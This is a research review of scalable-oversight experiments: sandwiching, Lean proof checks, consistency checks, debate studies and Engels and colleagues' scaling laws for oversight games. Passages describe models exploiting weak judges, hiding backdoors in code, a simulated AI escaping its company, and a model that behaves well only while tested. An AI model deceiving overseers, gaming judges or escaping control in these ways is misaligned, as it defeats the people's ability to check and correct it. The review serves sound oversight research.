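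Proof checkers have fewer weak points. Adamczewski and Bloom write that users still have to trust the core of Lean, Comparator and the isolated environment it runs in. Someone also has to check that the Lean statement means the same as the original. AI systems translated 18 of the 68 Erdős conjectures, and Bloom reviewed each. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) says errors may remain. A sound argument can also go unverified because formalising it takes too much work. One 18-page proof by an OpenAI model grew to 1.2 million lines of Lean, mostly because it relied on a result that Lean's library lacked.

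The weak point of the 100-argument design is the translation between informal steps and Lean. A Lean step may leave out a condition that the informal step includes, or the altered sentence may still have a true reading. Either error could make a label wrong, and a ten-point lead can be conclusive only if fewer than five of the 100 labels are wrong. Two people could compare every informal step with its Lean version. They would need to be able to read Lean but not to find the proof.

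Before using software tests, researchers should run them on several different correct solutions and on deliberately incomplete ones. If correct solutions fail, the tests are too strict, and if incomplete ones pass, the tests check too little. Epoch AI similarly tests its verifiers on related problems with known solutions, but it still removed two of the Open Problems in July 2026 because their verifiers could not identify correct solutions reliably enough.

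### Are these the tasks that need oversight?

Cotra prefers tasks without an automatic measure of success, which counts against this approach. If a program can distinguish good work from bad, developers can train the model on the program's ratings, so researchers using a question set with a hidden checker would be studying oversight where it is least needed.

Researchers can hide the checker's results from the overseers, as Bowman and colleagues did with an ordinary answer key. Someone who can't run Lean finds a proof as hard to judge as if Lean didn't exist, so the experiment can still show whether a method helps people tell a sound argument from a flawed one. The same approach works for training, as long as neither the researchers nor any other developer has used the checker to train the model. That is difficult to guarantee with a commercial model. If its developer rewarded it for passing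 tests, its remaining mistakes may be ones that tests tend to miss.

The reply doesn't cover everything that makes a fuzzy task hard. A proof consists of steps that are either true or false, and one false step is enough to reject it. Career advice or a summary of a research field can be bad even if every sentence is true, because of what it emphasises or leaves out. A method that works by finding a false step can't detect that kind of flaw, so success on proofs would be weak evidence that the method works for advice.

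Guo and colleagues' results also support the objection. They call a disputed requirement groundable if the reviewer has an independent check that can settle it. Their reviewers became reliable when they saw the results of a decisive check and were unreliable when they had only summaries or weaker tests. If overseers generally need a check like this, the methods that do well in experiments may be those that let overseers rebuild part of the checker, for example by writing their own tests. That is a good way to supervise software, but it won't work on tasks for which nobody can write a test.

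Planted errors can be used on more kinds of tasks than proofs and software tests, because researchers need to know only about the error they inserted. They can put a false claim into a summary of medical research, or remove a crucial warning, without being able to grade the rest of the summary. This is much closer to Cotra's fuzzy tasks. But the rest may contain mistakes nobody planted, and an overseer who finds one would appear to have raised a false alarm, so experts still have to review unexpected objections. Planted mistakes may also be easier to spot than a model's own, as with assigned wrong answers in debates.

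### Checks that need no answer

You can sometimes show that a model has made a mistake without knowing the right answer. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for answers that can't all be true. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it should give the team at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. A check like this needs a set of related questions and a rule that the true answers must satisfy. If the model's answers break the rule, at least one of them is wrong.

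They first tested this on Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any human. Rotating or mirroring a position without pawns or castling doesn't change who should win, so the program's evaluation should stay the same. On its scale from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win), the evaluations differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of 200,000 such positions and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions. In one position from a Master-level game, the program put its chance of winning at 68%, but after its own recommended move, the estimate fell to zero. An amateur can see that the program made an error without knowing the right move.

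Stronger play made such failures rarer but did not eliminate them. Letting the program search eight times as many positions before each evaluation reduced failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Deliberate searches found as many as nine times more failures than random sampling. Random checks will therefore find fewer and fewer failures as models improve.

Language models were much less consistent when forecasting. The table shows how often their answers broke each rule by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

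| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo, % | GPT-4, % |
|---|---|---|
| The chances of an event and its opposite add up to one | 52.6 | 10.9 |
| Rewording the question doesn't change the answer | 30.8 | 12.5 |
| Quantities such as sports records move in only one direction | 42.0 | 16.0 |
| Conditional chances obey Bayes' rule | 68.6 | 58.8 |

In a legal test, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases, it refused bail but would have granted it if the suspect's criminal record had been worse. A reader can see that these pairs of decisions are indefensible without knowing the right decision in any of the cases.

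An overseer can use consistency checks directly. Fluri and colleagues present them as a complement to methods in which people question a model to reach the right answer, since the checks aim to expose confident wrong answers. Researchers could also test whether assisted overseers answer more consistently than the model on questions that have no answer key.

But the checks can't show which of the conflicting answers is wrong, and they can't detect a mistake that the model makes consistently. A model with a coherent but false theory of disease could pass every check. Paleka and colleagues extended the method to ten rules of probability. A useless forecaster who gives every event a 50% chance satisfies seven of them, including the rules on opposites and rewording. One of the three rules this forecaster breaks is that the chance of two events both happening equals the chance of the first times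 the chance of the second given the first. The forecaster gives 50% for both events happening, when the rule requires half of 50%, or 25%.

The ten rules need a common measure of how bad a violation is. Paleka and colleagues treat the model's forecasts as prices in a betting market and calculate the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against them, whatever happens. For an event and its opposite with forecasts p and q, the profit is

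V = −2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

The profit is zero when the two forecasts, p and q, add up to 1. For forecasts of 50% and 60% it is about 0.01, and a check fails above that level. The same gap near 0% or 100% gives a larger profit because it is a more serious disagreement there.

Among the models Paleka and colleagues tested, less consistent forecasters also tended to have worse Brier scores once the events had happened. The correlation was above 0.9 for some consistency rules, including those on conditional probabilities, but weak for others. Consistency may therefore indicate how good a forecaster is long before the outcomes are known. For this purpose, they published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028. They hope the relationship will hold for stronger models and longer periods, but they could only test it on models from 2024 and events a few months away.

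Making a model more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate, even though the two are correlated. Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, which cut violations of that rule from 10.9% to 2.9%, but violations of the rewording rule rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusts its answers to related questions until nobody can profit from the differences. It became more consistent on the rules it used for the adjustment but not on the others, and its forecasts were no more accurate. Anyone who uses these checks to compare oversight methods should therefore hold back some rules and not train the model on them.

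## Judging what results below expert level say about oversight above it

An oversight experiment always needs some way to mark the overseer, whether that is an expert, an answer key or a hidden checker. But the AI systems that researchers most want to oversee are the ones whose work nobody can mark. Getting from one case to the other takes an argument with three premises:

1. A method lets non-experts judge a model's work as well as experts do.
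2. The method doesn't depend on who the overseer is. It uses none of the experts' knowledge, and it works for weaker and stronger overseers alike.
3. Nothing else that matters changes when the model overtakes the experts.

If all three are true, experts who use the method can oversee a model that is better than they are.

Cotra made a version of this argument in an appendix to her 2021 proposal. She assumed that researchers would keep the experts' knowledge out of their tools, and that similar tools would work in several domains and for people at several levels of ability. If so, she saw no particular reason for the tools to stop working when models go from slightly worse than the best humans to slightly better. She concluded that most of the research could happen while experts can still check the results. Her argument covers only a small step past the experts and leaves the third premise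 unstated.

Even the first premise is mostly unproven. On MMLU in 2022, the vote of the assisted overseers scored 12 points below the estimated expert score. Khan and colleagues' human judges scored much closer to people who had read the whole story, but the published score for those readers is probably too low.

### Objections to Cotra's proposal

One commenter under Cotra's post argued that any project that judges its success only by human feedback is doomed. Training on human feedback produces work that looks good to people, so it will also look good to the engineers and investors who inspect it. The commenter made an exception for sandwiching, because the experts can expose work that only looks good, as long as none of their data goes into training.

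The commenter still gave 80% odds that, without major conceptual progress, nobody would solve the sandwiching problem in a way that carries over to other domains. People have faced similar problems for centuries. A business owner knows what she wants from a contract, and her lawyer knows contract law, but an owner who knows both usually gets a better contract than an owner and a lawyer working together. If the commenter is right, the first premise fails.

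Cotra agreed that the experts must stay out of training entirely, but did not agree that failure was likely. She replied that few people had tried, that the problem could be anything from pretty easy to very hard, and that trying to solve it might produce the missing concepts. Another suggestion in reply was to give the overseer much more time. A business owner who could study the relevant law for a year might do as well as the expert. No one can spend a year on every contract, but AI might imitate this by having many copies of the overseer each handle a small part of the work. This would help only if the work divides into parts that a non-expert can judge.

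A different commenter objected to using experts as the standard at all. On moral questions, such as how much of your income to give to charity, two groups can disagree without either being mistaken, so getting one group to reproduce the other's opinions isn't the same as finding the truth. This is a good reason to exclude moral questions from the experiments, but not chemistry or programming.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger, both then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, commented on a draft of the post. Yudkowsky was more positive than Cotra had expected. He thought a useful test would be to build a system that doesn't fool easily fooled people, in a domain where people who are harder to fool can check it. He thought the test would work only if researchers don't try too many times or use too capable a system.

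The more oversight methods researchers test, the more useless ones are likely to pass by luck. Yudkowsky guessed that 19 out of 20 bright ideas in machine learning don't work especially well. Suppose researchers test 20 methods, of which one works. If their test passes a working method 80% of the time and a useless one 5% of the time, they should expect 0.8 correct passes and 0.95 false ones, so more than half of the passes would be false. Revising a method after each verdict from the experts, as the full sandwiching protocol allows, adds attempts, so researchers who do this need fresh questions for the final test.

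Yudkowsky objected mainly to the third premise. A method might work in an experiment because the AI can't yet model human psychology in detail, because researchers have trained it only lightly against the overseers' judgement, or because it meets the same kinds of situations in testing as in training. A much more capable system could change all three conditions, the last simply by affecting the world it acts in. Yudkowsky didn't think this made the experiments useless, but he wanted researchers to list the conditions in each one that its success might depend on.

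Most of the experiments meet the condition about training by not training the model at all. Bowman and colleagues considered success without retraining nearly as good as success under the full protocol, which seems too generous, because a model that isn't trained on the overseers' verdicts is under no pressure to find their weaknesses. In Wells and colleagues (2026), training debaters against a weaker judge improved accuracy in mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026).

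The most serious change would be a model that behaves well only while it needs to pass its tests. Cotra was very uncertain how much her proposal would help with this. She expected milder forms of deception to appear first, in models too weak to do much damage, where researchers could study them. Yudkowsky was less hopeful, since a capable enough model could also hide its intentions from inspection tools.

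Hubinger worried that the methods might not generalise, because researchers trying to get good medical advice out of GPT-3 would spend most of their effort on details specific to medicine. He would rather have them work directly on getting models to say everything they know. Cotra answered that a useful model was only a sign that researchers had picked a hard enough task, and that the techniques should be general. She also thought a call for honest models would lead people to correct mistakes they could easily see. Hubinger accepted this last point and found her proposal more convincing, but still expected a lot of useless product engineering.

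Cotra later published a post that deliberately assumed developers would make only naive safety efforts and described how AI systems could then end up taking over. When a reader asked whether she had given up on sandwiching, she said she was still fairly optimistic about it. She thought careful versions of debate and of methods that give the overseer help from AI could make a significant difference, and that something like sandwiching could test them.

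### Whether a method works for any overseer

Experiments can test the second premise directly by giving the same method to different overseers. Carro and colleagues did this with 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about scientific and technological developments that few people know well. One pair was about US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite statements. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words.

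The human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028). With a single adviser arguing for an assigned answer, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate had mixed effects on language model judges. When the researchers did not plant a belief beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed significance (p = 0.068). The two models were almost equally accurate at the start, so a judge's initial accuracy doesn't predict whether debate will help it.

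Carro and colleagues see the human result as support for debate as a route to human oversight, but the support is weak. The percentages fit a group of 92 judges, which would put the 95% confidence interval for the 57.6% accuracy after debate at about 47% to 68%. The judges may therefore have done no better than chance. Someone who copied GPT-5.2's answers without reading any debate would have scored about 85%. The researchers also asked some judges about a related statement to see whether the benefit carried over. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the difference was not significant (p = 1.0).

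Even the ranking of methods can depend on the overseer. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a format in which two advisers work through their disagreement step by step until they reach consensus. The weakest judges did 6.3% better with the consensus format than with debate, but two stronger groups did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. These figures come from one pair of advisers, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. If the pattern holds generally, researchers who test both formats on non-experts could choose the wrong one for experts.

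*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. In its experiments on code and logic tasks, one model proposed an answer, another criticised it, and a weaker model judged. Debate beat a single adviser only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to check. In two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, the judge checked far less once a critic was involved, and debate had no effect. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable.

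If these conditions hold generally, the second premise can be narrowed to a more testable claim, that the method works for any overseer who knows less than the critic and can check its claims. Experts overseeing a superhuman model would certainly know less than the critic, but it is much less clear whether they could still check its claims, since that study used tasks that a program can verify.

Another question is whether the method still works without the people who are good at it. *Confirmation bias* reports two tests of this. In Study 1, the researchers showed GPT-3.5 one conversation from each participant and told it to question itself the same way on 72 new questions, on which it normally scored 75%. They had promised some participants a bonus if their conversation raised accuracy by ten percentage points, but no conversation did. The best one reached 84.9%, mainly because its long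 exchanges led the model to reconsider its first answer, which a model can do without an overseer.

For the other test, the researchers trained GPT-4o on 72 research sessions from the two people who had done best without AI. On 362 new questions, it did no better than when it answered directly. Training on so few examples may have been a poor way to pass on a skill. But the two people's success may also have depended on judgement that doesn't show up in a record of their searches.

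### When the overseer falls further behind

The third premise is hard to test because nobody can yet run the experiment it describes, but researchers can measure what happens as the gap in ability between the overseer and the model grows. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) did this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* with 14 language models and four games. Where possible, each model played both sides of each game, as the overseer and as the opponent trying to get past it. No humans acted as overseers.

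They measured ability with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If H is the opponent's rating in a game and G is the overseer's, the overseer's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Two equal players each win half the time, and a player rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time. The researchers measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. For each side of each game, they fitted a line showing how that side's rating in the game changed with general ability.

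| Game | The overseer's task | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success at a gap of 400 points, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers find the one player who is secretly eliminating them | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5 |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7 |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malfunction planted in a program | Both sides improve, opponents faster | 10.0 |
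| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping its company | Overseers improve, the escaping AI barely does | 9.4 |

Debate has the highest win rate, at 51.7%, but that is barely better than guessing, since a judge who picks a side at random wins half the time. In the other games, a random player almost never wins, so win rates of around 10% are better than chance but still far too low to rely on.

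These estimates already assume that overseers work in steps where that helps, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed. Suppose overseers beat equally able opponents 91% of the time, and both sides' game ratings rise point for point with general ability. Against an opponent 400 points stronger, an overseer would win half the time in a single step. With two steps of 200 points each, overseers would win 76% of the time at each step and 58% overall. With three steps, they would win 56% overall. If overseers instead beat equally able opponents only half the time, they would succeed across the same 400-point gap 9% of the time in one step and 6% in two.

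So Cotra's small step past the experts can be repeated to reach much stronger models only if oversight is easy to begin with. A method that barely lets an expert oversee a slightly better model would probably fail somewhere in a chain of such steps. The calculation is optimistic because it treats the steps as independent. Engels and colleagues warn that errors in one step could carry over into the next.

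There are several reasons not to take the percentages literally. The 14 models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, so no two were 400 points apart, and the estimates assume that the fitted lines continue beyond that range. The researchers told the models to deceive, and models that learn to deceive in training may do it better. In Backdoor Code, stronger opponents won more often because they wrote more backdoors that worked. Those backdoors were no harder to detect, but a future model might also learn to hide them.

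*Confirmation bias* points to another problem in the debate results. Every judge got questions of the same difficulty, so the stronger judges may have known more of the answers without being better at evaluating the arguments. If so, their advantage would disappear on questions they couldn't answer themselves, which are the ones that matter for overseeing a superhuman model. The paper recommends testing harder questions as well as stronger models, and checking whether extra time helps or hurts an overseer who starts out with the wrong answer.

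Cotra suggested three ways to check a method once a model outperforms everyone. One is to compare the model's answers with later outcomes, as in her stock-picking example. Another is to develop tools for looking inside a model, starting with AlphaGo Zero, and see whether professional Go players can learn from the tools. The third still compares non-experts with experts, but gives both groups help. Ordinary people and hedge fund analysts would each train a stock-picking model with the best available assistance. If the method makes up for the ordinary people's lack of expertise, the two models should behave alike.

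Agreement between the two groups could also mean that both are copying the same assistant. Suppose each group independently accepts the assistant's answer on 95% of two-option questions and picks the other option on the rest. The groups would agree on about 90% of questions even if neither had supervised the assistant. The comparison is informative only if researchers also plant mistakes in the assistant's answers and count how often each group catches them.

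### What an old result still shows

An experiment's result still applies to the people, model and questions it tested, even after newer models master those questions. In 2022, the assisted overseers' vote on MMLU beat the model's best score by 12.4 percentage points. If about 3% of the answer keys are wrong, as the later audit suggests, the errors could account for at most six points of that lead, so the overseers' vote would still have beaten the model.

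Whether chatting with a current model would help people beat it depends on how it helped the overseers in 2022. They may have caught false claims by cross-examining the model, which might still work on a stronger one. But if they mostly deferred to it when they didn't know the answer, the same approach would gain little with today's models.

Researchers can separate the two explanations if they record each overseer's own answer and confidence before the model helps. They can then compare the assisted score with the model's score on only the questions where the overseer was guessing. If overseers beat the model there too, they are probably evaluating what it tells them. If they beat it only on questions they were already sure about, the old result is weak evidence about how well they would oversee models that know more than they do.

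Failures below expert level carry over to oversight above it better than successes do, because a better model leaves overseers fewer errors to correct. But a failure still applies only to overseers like those in the experiment. Old rankings of methods are even less dependable. The results on consensus and debate suggest that a ranking found in 2024 with weak judges and a moderate gap can reverse when the strength of the judges or the size of the gap changes.

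New experiments on an old dataset can support a somewhat broader claim if they test the oversight method at several gaps in ability between the overseer and the model. Researchers could have beginners, students and specialists use the method, each with an older model and a newer one. If the gain over copying the model's answers stays the same as the gap widens, that is some evidence that it will persist at slightly wider gaps. If the gain shrinks steadily, researchers can estimate the gap at which it would reach zero. Both conclusions are most reliable within the range of gaps tested.

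### What to report

Readers can judge how far a result on a saturated set carries if the study states four things:

- **The model and the date.** Companies can update a model without changing its name. Engels and colleagues ran most of their experiments over two months in 2025 and acknowledge that this may have happened during that time.
- **The deference baseline.** Researchers should measure it with the best prompting available and on the same questions.
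- **The estimated key error rate.** The study should say how the researchers arrived at it, and if they didn't audit the key, it should say so.
- **The number of questions that could show an effect.** These are the questions the model got wrong, excluding those whose keys are in doubt.

The table gives these for the 2022 experiment and for two possible experiments on GPQA Diamond. The 3.6% comes from Land and Bikel's screen. The counts in the fourth row include questions with doubtful answer keys, because the published figures don't make it possible to exclude them.

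| | MMLU in 2022 | Diamond with GPT-4o | Diamond with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and date | 52-billion-parameter assistant, 2022 | GPT-4o, May 2024 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
| Deference baseline, % | 65.6 | 50.3 | 96.3 |
| Estimated key error rate, % | About 3 | Up to 3.6 flagged | Up to 3.6 flagged |
| Questions the model gets wrong | About 34 of 100 | About 98 of 198 | About 7 of 198 |
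| Lead that wrong keys could explain, points | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Largest possible lead over copying, points | 34 | 50 | 4 |

An experiment with GPT-4o on Diamond can still show that a method helps people oversee GPT-4o, because errors in the answer key could not explain a lead of more than about seven points. An experiment with GPT-6 Astra could not produce a lead that large.
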